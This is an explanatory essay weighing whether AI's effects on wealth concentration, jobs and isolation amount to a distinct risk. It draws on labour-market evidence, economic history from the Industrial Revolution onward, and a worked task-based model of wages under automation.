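# Whether AI's effects on wealth, work and social isolation are a distinct category of risk

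## The three effects and what would make them a distinct risk

Artificial intelligence (AI) can now write text and computer code, answer customers' questions and keep people company. Critics say it concentrates wealth, takes work away from people and leaves them more alone. Critics said much the same of earlier technologies, from factory machinery to television and the internet, often with reason. So economists and people who study the risks of AI disagree about whether these effects are a distinct category of risk or the continuation of a long trend. The answer matters for policy because a new kind of harm may call for new laws and institutions, while existing ones may be enough to deal with a familiar harm.

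### One job search, several explanations

Irene Chang graduated from Georgia Tech in May 2026 with a degree in industrial and systems engineering. She had been looking for an entry-level data analyst job since the previous September. By August, she had sent around 450 applications and had about 19 interviews, but no offers (Gaines, 2026, *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder*). Chang suspects that AI is part of the reason. She said a beginner's skills matter but are also "something that AI can do very efficiently".

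The Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson thinks this has some merit. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from what people have written down, and so, largely, do new graduates. Experienced workers also know things that nobody wrote down, so they compete with the models less directly.

Other economists look elsewhere. Iscenko and Curto Millet, in *Looking for the Ladder*, blame interest rates. The US Federal Reserve began raising them in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out, and by the summer of 2023 it had added more than 5 percentage points, according to Axios' *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI* (2026). Firms facing dearer credit hire less, and many of the office jobs that AI might affect are in industries, such as finance and information, that are especially sensitive to the cost of borrowing. (Both economists work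 for Google, which sells AI. That is a reason to check their argument, not a reply to it.)

High-tech industries grew at a historically rapid pace in the early 2020s and have softened since, according to EPI's *Class of 2026*. A firm that hired too many people in 2021, during the pandemic, may have no opening for Chang in 2026 whether or not it uses AI. David Deming, an economist at Harvard, suspects remote work is to blame. He argues that beginners are harder to train from a distance, and that an employer who hires remotely can choose from experienced people all over the country.

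These explanations can all be partly true, and an employer's own account won't necessarily show which ones apply. In Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market*, the economist Jed Kolko points out that a chief executive can take more pride in attributing a hiring freeze to AI than in admitting to over-hiring. Brynjolfsson's own research group, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026), wrote in August that it could not yet say definitively whether AI was causing young workers' difficulties.

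Even if AI turned out to be the reason Chang has no job, she would not necessarily have suffered a new kind of harm. Graduates struggled to find work after the 2008 financial crisis and again after the pandemic began, as Zahn (2026) notes in *Is AI to blame for hiring woes faced by college graduates?*, and machines were taking over people's tasks long before either. People often confuse the question of whether AI caused a harm with the question of whether the harm is new.

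### What exactly AI is supposed to do

The wealth claim is that AI raises the share of wealth belonging to people who already own a great deal, beyond what it would have been without AI. Wealth is what a household owns, such as land, a house, shares or a business. Income is what it receives over a period, which for most people is mostly wages but can also include dividends, interest and rent. The top fifth of US households received 52 percent of income in 2024, according to *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards*, a speech Barr (2026) gave as a governor of the Federal Reserve. Wealth is more concentrated, with the top tenth of households holding 59 percent of it and the bottom half less than 3 percent. Wealth also compounds, because owners can reinvest what their assets earn, while a household living on wages has little to invest.

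AI could widen the gap simply by making shares in AI companies more valuable. It could also do so by moving income from workers to owners, and here the usual measure is the labour share, the part of national income that workers receive as pay and benefits. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share of output has declined since 1947* (2017) gives the calculation:

labour share = workers' compensation ÷ economic output over the same period

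A falling labour share doesn't mean that wages fell. Say a firm produces $100 million of output and pays its workers $60 million, a labour share of 60 percent. New software raises output to $120 million and pay to $66 million. The workers are 10 percent better off, but the labour share has dropped to 55 percent. A falling labour share also doesn't prove that wealth became more concentrated, because that depends on who owns the capital. If the extra profit went to pension funds covering most of the population, it would be spread much more widely than if it went to a few founders.

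The claim about work is that AI reduces demand for human labour. Employers can dismiss people (job loss), leave posts unfilled (lost hiring) or keep people on for less money (lower pay), and each shows up in different statistics. Chang's problem, whatever its cause, is lost hiring. Nobody laid her off, so a count of layoffs would not include her. The St. Louis Fed's *It's (Still) the Business Cycle* explains that young people feel a hiring slowdown first because they depend on new openings to get into work.

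Iscenko and Curto Millet imagine an occupation that has the same number of workers at every age from 22 to 65 and stops all hiring for a year without dismissing anyone. The 22-year-olds turn 23 and no one replaces them, while the 25-year-olds turn 26. The number of workers aged 22 to 25 therefore falls by a quarter, even though no one has lost a job.

The claim about work also has a weak and a strong version, and much of the public argument switches between them. The weak version is that some people in some occupations lose out, perhaps for years, while others find new work. The strong version is that the economy as a whole comes to need fewer workers.

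Which of these is more likely depends partly on whether AI automates work or assists with it. Automating a task means having the machine do it in place of a person, while assisting (economists usually say "augmenting") means helping the person do it faster or better. The two can overlap. Barr gives the example of the spreadsheet, which automated the simpler parts of basic accounting and so made accountants more productive. Assistance can also eliminate jobs. If three people with a good tool can do what four did before, and customers want no more of the product, the firm needs one fewer person.

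Researchers often try to study this with a measure called AI exposure, an estimate of how much of an occupation's work AI can do or speed up. A high score alone doesn't show whether AI will replace people in the occupation or help them. Exposure also differs from usage, which is how much people in the occupation actually use AI. Kolko notes that several clerical and office occupations rank high on potential exposure but low on current usage.

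The isolation claim also has two parts, social isolation and loneliness. Social isolation is an objective condition. Social Justice Ireland's *Reframing Loneliness as a Public Health Issue* reproduces the World Health Organization (WHO) definition of it as having few roles, relationships and interactions with other people. Loneliness is a feeling, which WHO's *Social connection linked to improved health and reduced risk of early death* describes as the pain that comes from a gap between the connections people want and the ones they have. A person can have either without the other. For example, a widower with one weekly visitor may be content, while a student in a crowded dormitory may be lonely.

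With AI, isolation and loneliness could move in opposite directions. Someone who spends every evening talking to an AI companion (a chatbot designed or used for friendship, romance or emotional support) might feel less lonely while seeing fewer people. The claim that AI "leaves people more alone" therefore combines two claims that need separate evidence. One is that AI takes the place of time with others, and the other is that it leaves people wanting more company than they have.

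### Five tests of distinctness

AI is usually compared with general-purpose technologies, which spread through most of the economy, keep improving and prompt further inventions. Barr lists electricity, the telephone and personal computers with internet access. There are at least five ways to test whether AI's harms count as different from those of these technologies.

The cause test is whether the harm would be absent without AI. To apply it, one has to estimate what would have happened in the same years if nobody had built the technology. If Chang would have had no offers in that world either, her case fails the test. The US labour share shows why this comparison matters. It fell to 52.9 percent in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, as GDN Online reported, but it had already been falling for decades, partly because of weaker trade unions and globalisation.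 AI can't have caused that long decline, though it might have added to the recent drop. The answer will seldom be a plain yes or no, so one has to estimate how much of the harm AI added.

A harm passes the mechanism test if it comes about in a way that no earlier technology's harms did. Software that takes over a clerk's filing fails the test, because machines have long replaced people at particular tasks. In Transformer's *Why no one can agree on what AI will do to jobs*, the economist Anton Korinek describes a mechanism that would be new. After earlier inventions, people who lost their work could move into new kinds of job. A weaver displaced by the power loom, for example, could take an office job that the loom couldn't do. Korinek argues that sufficiently intelligent machines would learn the new jobs too and do them more efficiently, leaving people with "nothing to switch to".

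Scale and speed form a single test of whether AI causes a familiar harm so widely or so fast that the usual ways of recovering stop working. If an occupation shrinks over twenty years, many of its older workers can retire and students can choose something else. Three years is too short for that, which is why SIEPR's *What is really happening to jobs?*, a Stanford policy brief, treats the two timetables as different policy problems. In an interview with Lichtenberg (2026), *‘It’s not going away’*, Brynjolfsson predicted that AI would be bigger than the Industrial Revolution and "10 times faster". One weakness of the test is that nobody has agreed how much faster a change must be to meet it.

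The remedy test is whether the harm calls for measures aimed at AI. Unemployment benefit doesn't depend on why a person lost their job, so a job loss that it can repair fails the test. A harm would pass if the only way to prevent it were a rule about how companion chatbots may talk to children, because that rule would be aimed at AI. Iscenko and Curto Millet worry that a wrong diagnosis will lead to the wrong remedy. For example, if Chang can't get a job because interest rates are high, restricting AI won't help her.

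Unlike the other four tests, cohesion applies to the three effects as a group. They might belong together if one led to another, for instance if the money saved on wages went to shareholders while the dismissed workers lost the daily company of their colleagues. Coming from the same technology isn't enough. Electricity can start house fires and electric light can keep people awake, but no one treats fires and poor sleep as a single risk.

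There is some reason to doubt that the arguments about these effects, at least, belong in one category. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to analyze what guests on a long-running podcast had said about AI. Optimists and pessimists about jobs disagreed mostly about what will happen and why, and above all about whether history is still a guide. Optimists and pessimists about companionship also seemed to disagree about what a real human connection is, though there were too few arguments to be sure. For example, Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the companion app Replika, pointed to measured reductions in loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman didn't dispute the measurements, but doubted that comfort from an artificial partner was the good they were supposed to measure. More employment data wouldn't help resolve that disagreement, and more data on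 loneliness might not help much either.

### Why the answer depends on the test

If an insurer installs an AI system and dismisses claims clerks who would otherwise have kept their jobs, the harm passes the cause test. It fails on mechanism, because machines have taken over routine tasks before. It probably fails on remedy too, if benefits and retraining would help the clerks as much as they would help anyone else out of work. Whether it passes on scale and speed depends on how many other insurers do the same in the same year.

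Suppose a man who lives alone talks to an AI companion every night. Without it, he would have watched television and seen just as few people. His isolation fails the cause test, but the route to it is new because the companion answers him and remembers what he said yesterday, which television could not do. Banning the companion would not make him less isolated, since he would go back to watching television.

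Large AI firms benefit from having more data and computing power than their rivals, and Barr observes that such advantages have concentrated markets before. But AI also helps its makers build better AI, and he thinks the resulting lead "may prove to be unprecedented". If he is right, the concentration of wealth could count as a distinct risk because of its scale, even though the obvious remedies would still be competition law and taxes on capital, neither of which was invented for AI.

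Whether these effects are a distinct risk depends on the test used, and the main positions differ partly in the tests they rely on. On the continuity view, AI's social and economic effects are the same as those of earlier general-purpose technologies. On the difference-in-kind view, AI can replace human labour as a whole, so past recoveries might not be repeated. On the amplifier view, the harms are old but AI makes them larger, faster or harder to reverse. Someone who holds the continuity view can therefore accept that AI deprived Irene Chang of her first job and still deny that this is a new kind of harm.

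## The case that AI repeats what earlier technologies did

Queen Elizabeth I refused a patent for a knitting machine in 1589. John Maynard Keynes warned about the effect of machines on jobs in 1930, as did John F. Kennedy when he won the Democratic nomination for president in 1960. The economist Erik Hurst described these episodes in a talk summarised in Chicago Booth's *Industrial Revolution to AI*. In 1978 the BBC advertised a programme about the microprocessor with the warning that the technology would "cost millions of jobs". The same text could describe AI with very minor changes, according to Chicago Booth Review's *Even Economists Aren’t Sure What AI Will Do to the Job Market* (2026).

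People who hold the continuity view start from this history. Machines took over a great deal of work, yet most people still ended up with jobs, usually better paid than the old ones. The view is compatible with some people having been hurt, and its more careful defenders accept that some were.

### Why a powerful technology can change the economy slowly

The best-known statement of the view is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published in 2025. They compare AI to electricity and expect it to change most work profoundly, but they dispute that the economy will change as quickly as AI models improve.

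A new capability has to go through four stages before it affects somebody's job, according to Narayanan's *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for a talk on the essay. First, researchers invent a method, such as the large language model. Companies then turn it into products, such as an editor that writes computer code. Next, individuals try the products and learn what they are good for. Last, organisations, laws and social norms adapt, which usually takes longest because many people have to change together.

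Different things limit how fast each stage can proceed. An AI system that passes the bar exam has shown a capability, but answering exam questions is not what lawyers do at work. A law firm needs a product that doesn't invent court cases, and staff who know when to check its output. Improving the model further may reduce the invented cases but do little to help staff learn when to check.

The most often cited precedent is the electric factory. Electric motors were on sale in the late nineteenth century, yet in the United States they had little effect on productivity growth until the 1920s. The economic historian Paul David, quoted in *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, attributed much of the delay to factories laid out for steam or water power, which still worked and were unprofitable to replace. According to the University of Sussex's *AI’s emergence does not guarantee a raw deal for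 workers* (2021), Nicholas Crafts, another economic historian, found that the productivity benefits of past industrial revolutions took up to 40 years to become significant.

Paul Krugman calls electricity a good choice of comparison but wants equal weight given to other episodes, including the 1990s productivity boom from information technology, which faded disappointingly early. So anyone who argues that AI will repeat the past still has to say which episode it will repeat.

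Slow change matters to the argument because it gives people time to retire or to train for something else. On the scale and speed test, then, Narayanan and Kapoor would say that AI fails to stand out. (Whether firms are in fact adopting it slowly is disputed, and the employment evidence bears on that.)

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI's effects will be gradual even if its capabilities keep advancing rapidly, so neither a weak model nor a breakthrough should count as evidence for or against their view. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, written after their original essay had become popular, they complain about readers who came to agree with them because OpenAI's GPT-5 was disappointing. Their position is consistent, but it means that a lot of the news about AI can't test their theory, and the evidence has to come from what firms and workers do with the models. They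 also accept that their whole thesis might be wrong, and think this more likely if AI systems become able to improve themselves.

A technology that is "normal" in the essay's sense can still do harm. The essay lists "massive job losses in specific occupations", worsening working conditions, rising inequality and concentration of power among the risks, and argues that these deserve more attention than the catastrophic risks associated with superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human). It uses the Industrial Revolution as a precedent for both the harms and the benefits. The effects of a normal technology can also be unpredictable. The later guide says that the spread of AI companions surprised most observers, and compares this with the unforeseen social effects of cars and social media.

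Narayanan and Kapoor describe AI in this context as an amplifier of society's existing instabilities, which is close to the amplifier view. They and the holders of that view disagree mainly about whether the amplification is big enough to deserve its own category.

### The lump-of-labour fallacy

If every automated task permanently eliminated a job, slow change would only delay the trouble. The continuity view therefore also depends on a second argument about where new work comes from.

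Suppose a town buys 1,000 coats a year, and a machine cuts the time a tailor needs to make each one from ten hours to five. If the town still buys 1,000 coats, the tailors lose half their work. Stopping the calculation there assumes that an economy contains a fixed amount of work, which economists call the lump-of-labour fallacy.

The calculation is incomplete because coats now cost less to make. If competition lowers the price, people may buy more of them, and at 2,000 coats a year the tailors work as many hours as before. If nobody wants a second coat, customers have money left over for shoes or restaurant meals, which other people have to make. If the price doesn't fall, the machine's owner has the extra money to spend or invest. New tasks may also appear, such as repairing the machines or designing styles that were too expensive to sew by hand. Economists call the loss of tasks to machines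 displacement and the creation of new tasks for people reinstatement.

Cotton spinning shows how earlier machines reduced the need for labour. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, report that spinning 100 pounds of cotton into yarn took over 50,000 hours of labour in the early 1700s. It took 2,000 hours with the spinning machine that Samuel Crompton introduced around 1780, and 300 hours by about 1795. Just to keep spinners as busy as in 1780, the industry would have had to spin nearly seven times as much yarn.

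But displaced spinners could move into weaving. The cheap yarn had to be woven into cloth, and weavers still worked by hand, at home, in a trade that was easy to learn and cheap to enter. Thousands of people took it up, many of them former spinners, and the years from about 1780 to 1800 were a golden age for weavers. Workers had rioted against spinning machines in 1779, but they made no further attempts to stop them, because growing trade soon absorbed anyone who lost work.

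Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel Prize-winning AI pioneer, expects AI to cause massive unemployment, but by the same reasoning he makes an exception for health care. He argues that if doctors became five times as efficient, people could have five times as much care for the same price, and that there is almost no limit to how much care people want (quoted in Ma (2026), *‘Godfather of AI’ says the technology will create massive unemployment*).

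In 2016, Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Narayanan contrasts this with a projection that radiology will grow for decades. He suggests that a job may be more than the list of tasks it contains, and he doesn't think the explanation is some skill at which radiologists still outperform AI. Radiology is a good example, but it is only one occupation, and people remember it because the forecast was wrong. Narayanan's comparison with the internet is more mixed. He says the internet ruined some professions while helping workers in the vast majority of jobs.

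The lump-of-labour argument is also easy to overuse. It shows that less work per coat needn't mean less work overall, but not that the tailors will get the new work, that it will pay as well, or even that people will do it, since a machine could in principle make the shoes too. These gaps matter because cotton workers later fared much worse.

### The weavers and Engels' pause

Factory owners adopted increasing numbers of power looms during the 1810s. This time the machine did the weavers' own job. Acemoglu and Johnson report that handloom weavers' real wages (what their pay could buy) fell by more than half between 1806 and 1820. Over a few decades, a smaller number of power-loom workers replaced several hundred thousand skilled weavers. The new workers earned less and worked in dangerous conditions.

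David Ricardo, one of the founders of modern economics, changed his mind about machinery over the same years. In 1819 he told the House of Commons that it did not reduce the demand for labour. Two years later he added a chapter to his main work saying that his opinion had undergone "a considerable change". The exact reason is unknown, but Acemoglu and Johnson think the weavers' distress probably influenced him, since he was then a member of Parliament and their protests were hard to miss.

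Wages could fall even though productivity rose throughout, because an employer decides whether to hire by looking at what one more worker would add (marginal productivity), which can differ from output divided by the number of workers (average productivity). Suppose ten weavers in a workshop make 100 yards of cloth a day. The owner buys power looms, and now four people make 200 yards. Average productivity has risen from 10 yards to 50, but a fifth person, with no loom to look after, would add almost nothing, so the owner has no reason to hire her or to raise anyone's pay.

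In *Engels' pause*, the economic historian Robert Allen (2009) found a milder version of the weavers' experience among British workers as a whole. He named the episode after Friedrich Engels, who described the poverty of English workers in the 1840s. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 46 percent, but the average real wage rose by only 12 percent. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90 percent and the real wage by 123 percent.

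Allen's yearly growth rates show where the pause was deepest:

| Period | Output per worker, growth per year | Real wage, growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.26% | 0.39% |
| 1800–1830 | 0.63% | 0.00% |
| 1830–1860 | 1.12% | 0.86% |
| 1860–1900 | 1.03% | 1.61% |

For thirty years the famous inventions of the Industrial Revolution raised output, but the average worker gained nothing from it. The gains went to the owners of capital. Between the late eighteenth century and the middle of the nineteenth, capital's share of national income rose from 20 percent to over 40, while labour's share fell from about 60 percent to around half and landowners' share also fell. The yearly return on capital rose from about 10 percent to more than 20.

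To explain why this started and stopped, Allen used a small model of the economy. Its first equation is

Y = f(AL, K, T)

where Y is output, L is the number of workers, K is capital such as mills and machines, and T is land. A stands for technology that makes each worker more productive. The second equation keeps track of capital:

capital this year = capital last year + investment − wear and tear

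In the standard version of this model, investment is a fixed fraction of everybody's income. Allen instead made it depend on income from property, because property owners did most of the saving. In his version, new technology raises the demand for machines while they are still scarce, so profits rise and wages stay flat. This widens inequality, but it also gives owners more profit to invest in machines. After some decades there is enough capital for the technology, and wages begin to rise along with output.

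Some historians dispute Allen's account and attribute the pause to bad luck. Poor harvests and the Napoleonic Wars made food expensive, and the Corn Laws, which taxed imported grain, kept it expensive until 1846. If they are right, the pause is weaker evidence about the effects of machines. Allen replies that a simple model without these events already fits the history well. Gregory Clark, another economic historian, denies that there was a pause. He estimates that wages grew faster and output more slowly than in Allen's figures, which would make workers the winners. Allen finds Clark's figures unconvincing. This dispute is about the average worker, however, and Acemoglu and Johnson call the collapse of weavers' wages "incontrovertible".

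Over Allen's two periods combined, output per worker rose to about 2.8 times its 1780 level by 1900, and the real wage rose to about 2.5 times. Comparing only those two years shows progress that workers shared in, but someone who started work in 1780 would probably have died before seeing much of it. *If AI is normal technology, history is not reassuring* objects that long-run averages can hide such delays. The essay accepts the comparison with past technologies but argues that it is alarming, because the harm from large technological changes can last for generations even when the final result is good.

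Crafts is more hopeful. He thinks history gives no reason to believe a bad outcome for workers is inevitable, and the spinners' experience supports him. But their experience doesn't support the version of the continuity view in which the economy provides for displaced people within a few years.

### Farms, robots, computers and large firms

The decline of farm work in the United States during the twentieth century is a much happier example. Agriculture was the country's largest occupation in 1900, employing about 41 percent of workers. By 2000 it employed about 2 percent, according to the economist David Autor's *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?* (2015), but unemployment had not risen by a similar amount.

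Hurst suggests asking whether a technology helps workers or replaces them, whether the people it replaces can use their skills elsewhere, what stands in the way of their moving, and how fast the change is happening. Farm workers did fairly well on skills and speed, because factories were growing when tractors arrived and the gap in skills was small. Factory workers have done worse over the past 25 years. About 2 million men dropped out of the workforce as manufacturing declined, and no neighbouring industry could take them. Unemployment figures can leave these men out completely, because they include only people who are looking for work.

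Robots are part of the factory story, and Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo studied them in *Robots and Jobs* (2020). They measured each American area's exposure to robots by combining its existing mix of industries with how fast each industry was adopting robots, using other countries' experience as a guide. Simply comparing towns that had many robots with towns that had few wouldn't have worked, because factories might buy robots for the same reason that their town was losing jobs. With their measure, a place that had long made cars counted as heavily exposed whether or not its own factories were in trouble.

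Areas with more exposure to robots lost jobs and pay relative to the others. After allowing for trade between areas, which spreads some of the benefit of cheaper goods, Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated that one more robot per thousand workers lowers wages by 0.42 percent and the share of people in work by 0.2 percentage points, or 200 fewer people with a job per 100,000 adults. The effect is far too small to suggest the end of work, but it is clearly negative, which the lump-of-labour argument does not predict. New demand did not make up for the lost work, at least over the years the study covered.

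Computers affected offices as well as factories. Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane, in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (2003), found that computers replaced people at tasks that follow explicit rules, such as bookkeeping, and helped people whose work involved solving problems or complicated communication. Many of the rule-following jobs paid middling wages. Their share of employment shrank, while the shares of well-paid professional work and low-paid services such as cleaning and care grew. Economists call this the hollowing-out of the middle. People in both the well-paid and the low-paid jobs count as employed, despite the difference in pay.

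This had a large effect on pay. In *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in US Wage Inequality* (2022), Acemoglu and Restrepo compared groups of workers defined by age, sex, education and other characteristics. The groups whose relative wages fell tended to be those that had specialised in routine tasks in industries that automated quickly. Their losses accounted for 50 to 70 percent of the changes in the US wage structure over four decades. *What Can the Early Industrial Revolution Teach Us About Technology and Work*, from the MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative, adds that automation since 1980 has reduced affected workers' real wages, not just their pay relative to other people's.

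Knowable Magazine's *What happens to the weavers* reports that some economists think AI could bring back middle-skill jobs that computers took away, for instance by allowing people with less training to do parts of an expert's job. AI could also put whole sectors out of work. Both outcomes have precedents, so a bookkeeper can't tell which to expect just from the claim that AI will repeat the past.

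Earlier technologies also concentrated wealth. Richard Arkwright grew very rich from cotton spinning, while Samuel Crompton, whose machine was at least as important, died poor. In recent decades the comparable winners have been large companies. In *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* (2020), Autor and four colleagues found that most of the fall in workers' share of national income came from sales moving towards a few very productive firms, whose wage bills were small compared with their revenue, rather than from typical firms paying workers a smaller part of their income.

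Suppose one firm spends 70 percent of its income on workers and another spends 40 percent. If they are the same size, the labour share for the two together is 55 percent. If the second firm grows until it has three quarters of the market, the combined share falls to 47.5 percent, even though neither firm has changed the share it spends on workers. Technology is a likely reason for such growth, because software costs a lot to write and almost nothing to copy, but globalisation and weak competition policy may also have contributed.

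The record supports the continuity view's main claim, since none of these technologies left a large part of the population permanently without work, despite predictions that they would. It also supports much of what critics of AI fear. Some workers lost income for the rest of their working lives, and owners took a larger share of the gains, sometimes for half a century. If recovery from AI's effects took until 2060, it would do little to help Irene Chang.

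### Whether to blame the machine or the economic system

Some people conclude from this history that the economic system is the real problem, not the machines. Hinton told the Financial Times in 2025 that rich people would use AI to replace workers, making a few people much richer and most people poorer. He added, "That's not AI's fault, that is the capitalist system."

The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang said in an interview that most fears about technology are really fears about "how capitalism will use technology against us", as quoted in NDIAS's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*. In *Will AI Become New McKinsey*, Chiang (2023) compares AI to a management consultancy. Firms can hire consultants to help them cut their wage bills, but few, if any, consultancies work for labour. In a passage reproduced in *Artificial Intelligence McKinsey*, he asks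 what the point of greater efficiency is if the savings go only to shareholders.

This argument has some merit, because the same AI software can affect workers differently depending on who owns the firm. Suppose AI lets the 100 staff of an insurance office do their work in half the time. If the staff own the firm, they might all go home at lunchtime on the same pay. If outside shareholders own it, they might prefer to keep 50 people and take the savings as profit.

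British history also offers some support for the view that the economic system affects whether workers benefit from new machines. Before 1832, fewer than 10 percent of adult men could vote, and workers had no legal right to bargain collectively over pay. Acemoglu and Johnson consider this critical to understanding why productivity gains didn't reach workers. But weavers had no vote during their golden age either. Between 1780 and 1820 their fortunes changed much more than the political system did, and the obvious difference was that spinning machines created work for weavers while power looms took it away. The effect on workers therefore also depends on what the machine does.

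Even if capitalism is to blame for AI's harms, those harms could still be unprecedented. Hinton expects massive unemployment, which is hardly a continuation of the past two centuries. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) agree with him that the real danger may be the economic system, and they want it to pursue wellbeing instead of growth. Yet they also think AI differs from earlier technologies, because it substitutes directly for thinking and might learn to improve itself.

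Chiang still holds AI partly responsible. He says that technology and capitalism are now so intertwined that they are hard to tell apart, and that unless people find ways for AI to reduce the concentration of wealth, it will be hard to call AI neutral. Narayanan advises in his slides worrying about "unchecked capitalism, not superintelligence". He, Chiang and Hinton agree on where to look for the cause, which matters mainly for deciding whether the remedy should target AI or the rules of the economy.

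### The working horse

The main objection to the continuity view is that past recoveries don't guarantee future ones. No economic law ensures that displaced workers will find other work, and one kind of worker stopped being able to find it.

*Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?* (2015), by Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, takes up a comparison between human workers and horses that the economist Wassily Leontief made in the 1980s. The number of horses and mules in the United States grew sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 21 million, even as the railway and the telegraph spread. An observer in 1900 could have concluded that new technology had always been good for horses' employment. But after the car and the tractor arrived, the number fell to about 3 million by 1960.

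Cheaper transport created new demand and new kinds of work, but engines did that work instead of horses. So although it is a fallacy to assume that the amount of work is fixed (the lump-of-labour fallacy), new work may not go to those a technology displaces.

Defenders of the continuity view can fairly reply that people are unlike horses in the ways that matter. Horses provided little except muscle power, so one invention could replace nearly all they offered. A person who loses a job can learn another. People can also own shares in the machines, as Brynjolfsson and McAfee point out, and vote for a government that taxes the owners. They often want other people to serve them, teach them or play football for them, even where a machine would do. People also decide what the work is for. Narayanan predicts that most tasks will eventually consist of specifying what AI should do and keeping it under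 control. He compares this with the Industrial Revolution, which also changed almost completely what people meant by work.

Shares and votes could protect people's incomes but wouldn't give anyone a job, so they address the fear of poverty better than the fear of being unnecessary. The ability to learn is the more important difference, but the Industrial Revolution never tested its limit. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, observes that brain power took over when machines replaced muscle power, and asks what brain power will do once machines replace that too. One answer is to supervise AI, provided that people remain better or cheaper supervisors than another AI would be.

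In a May 2026 poll by Chicago Booth's Clark Center, US economists were asked whether AI would substantially raise unemployment in rich countries over ten years. Weighted by confidence, almost two-thirds were uncertain, a quarter thought it would not, and fewer than 10 percent thought it would. Aaron Edlin of Berkeley wrote that past innovations had not substantially raised unemployment, but added that "this time could be different."

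Ricardo published his change of mind about machinery in 1821. In a private letter that June, he wrote that if machines could do all the work that labour did, there would be no demand for labour. No machine of the time came close to doing that, and the weavers' children could find other work.

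## The case that AI breaks the historical pattern

People who hold the difference-in-kind view take Ricardo's "if" seriously. They mostly accept the continuity view's history, including the parts that turned out well. They say those parts turned out well because each earlier machine could do only certain kinds of work, which left the rest to people. If a machine could learn any new task as cheaply as a person can, it would take the new tasks along with the old ones, and reinstatement (the creation of new tasks for people) would fail.

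Such a machine is usually called artificial general intelligence, or AGI. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) defines it as AI that can perform every task humans can. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) found that some experts expect AI to take over only part of human labour, while others expect it to take over nearly all of it, so that people might take part in the economy only as consumers and owners of capital. Only near-complete replacement would clearly break the historical pattern.

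### Why inventing new jobs might not help

Korinek and Suh don't dispute that technology usually creates new tasks, but they think these are only new combinations of smaller, old ones. Prompt engineering, for example, is the job of writing instructions for an AI model. It consists of deciding what one wants, drafting a request, reading the result, judging it and choosing whether to try again. People did all of those things long before chatbots existed. A machine that can do each of the small tasks can also do any job that combines them, including jobs nobody has thought of yet.

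Speed is another problem, because AI keeps improving while displaced workers retrain. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, warns in Transformer that AI may end up "chasing everyone who's chasing jobs".

JVI's *Labor Market Challenges in the Age of AI* (2024), a set of slides by Korinek, divides economic history by which input was scarce. Before industrialisation, it was land. In the industrial age, firms could build more machines but not more workers, so labour became the scarce input, which made it valuable. With AGI, firms could produce labour too, by running more copies of the software.

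### A model of tasks and wages

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, Automation and Work*, set out a model that makes the disagreement easier to pin down. Producing anything takes a range of tasks. Capital, meaning machines and software, can do a share of them, I, and only people can do the remaining share, 1 − I. Spread the economy's capital, K, evenly over the first group and each task gets K/I. Spread its labour, L, over the second group and each task gets L/(1 − I). In the simplest version of the model, total output is

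Y = (K/I)^I × (L/(1 − I))^(1 − I)

The two parts multiply because the tasks depend on one another. A restaurant that buys a hundred ovens but hires no extra waiters won't serve a hundred times as many dinners.

In a competitive market, employers pay a worker what one more worker would add to output, which here comes to

wage = (1 − I) × Y / L

Automation therefore pulls the wage in two directions. It raises output, Y, but it shrinks the share of output that goes to workers, 1 − I. (This version fixes the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily capital can stand in for labour, at 1.)

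Suppose an economy has one unit of labour and ten units of capital, and machines can do 40 percent of the tasks. Output is about 4.9 and the wage about 2.95. Then AI raises the share of tasks machines can do to 80 percent. Output more than doubles, to 10.4, but workers now get a fifth of it instead of three fifths, so the wage falls by 30 percent, to 2.08.

If nothing else changed, they would stay that way. But the return on each unit of capital has roughly quadrupled, from 0.20 to 0.83, so owners have good reason to invest. Once capital has grown to 30 units, the wage is about 5.0, well above where it started. How long the recovery takes depends on how fast capital grows. At 5 percent a year, the wage would take about nine years to return to 2.95. On Allen's account, Engels' pause ended in much the same way, through the growth of capital.

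New tasks for people would help too. If they brought the machines' share back down from 80 to 70 percent, the wage with ten units of capital would rise from 2.08 to about 2.77, even though this formula doesn't count the new tasks as more productive than the old ones. Acemoglu and Restrepo consider new tasks the more powerful force against automation, but that force was weakening before chatbots existed. *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) attributed the slower growth of US employment over the previous three decades partly to weaker creation of new tasks and partly to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing.

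So the model can describe both a painful transition and a full recovery. The difference-in-kind view is about what happens when I keeps rising.

### When machines can do every task

With ten units of capital, the wage peaks at about 3.2, when machines can do a little over half of the tasks, and then declines. The formula assumes that people work only on tasks that machines can't do, which stops being true when machines can do ten elevenths of the tasks, or about 91 percent. So few tasks are then left for people alone that some workers have to compete with machines on the others. Korinek and Suh assume that a unit of labour and a unit of capital do those tasks equally well, so a worker now adds only as much output as a unit of capital. Output is K + L and the wage is 1.

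| Tasks machines can do | Capital | Output | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 10 | 4.9 | 2.95 | 60% |
| 80% | 10 | 10.4 | 2.08 | 20% |
| 80% | 30 | 25.1 | 5.01 | 20% |
| 100% | 10 | 11 | 1 | 9% |
| 100% | 30 | 31 | 1 | 3% |

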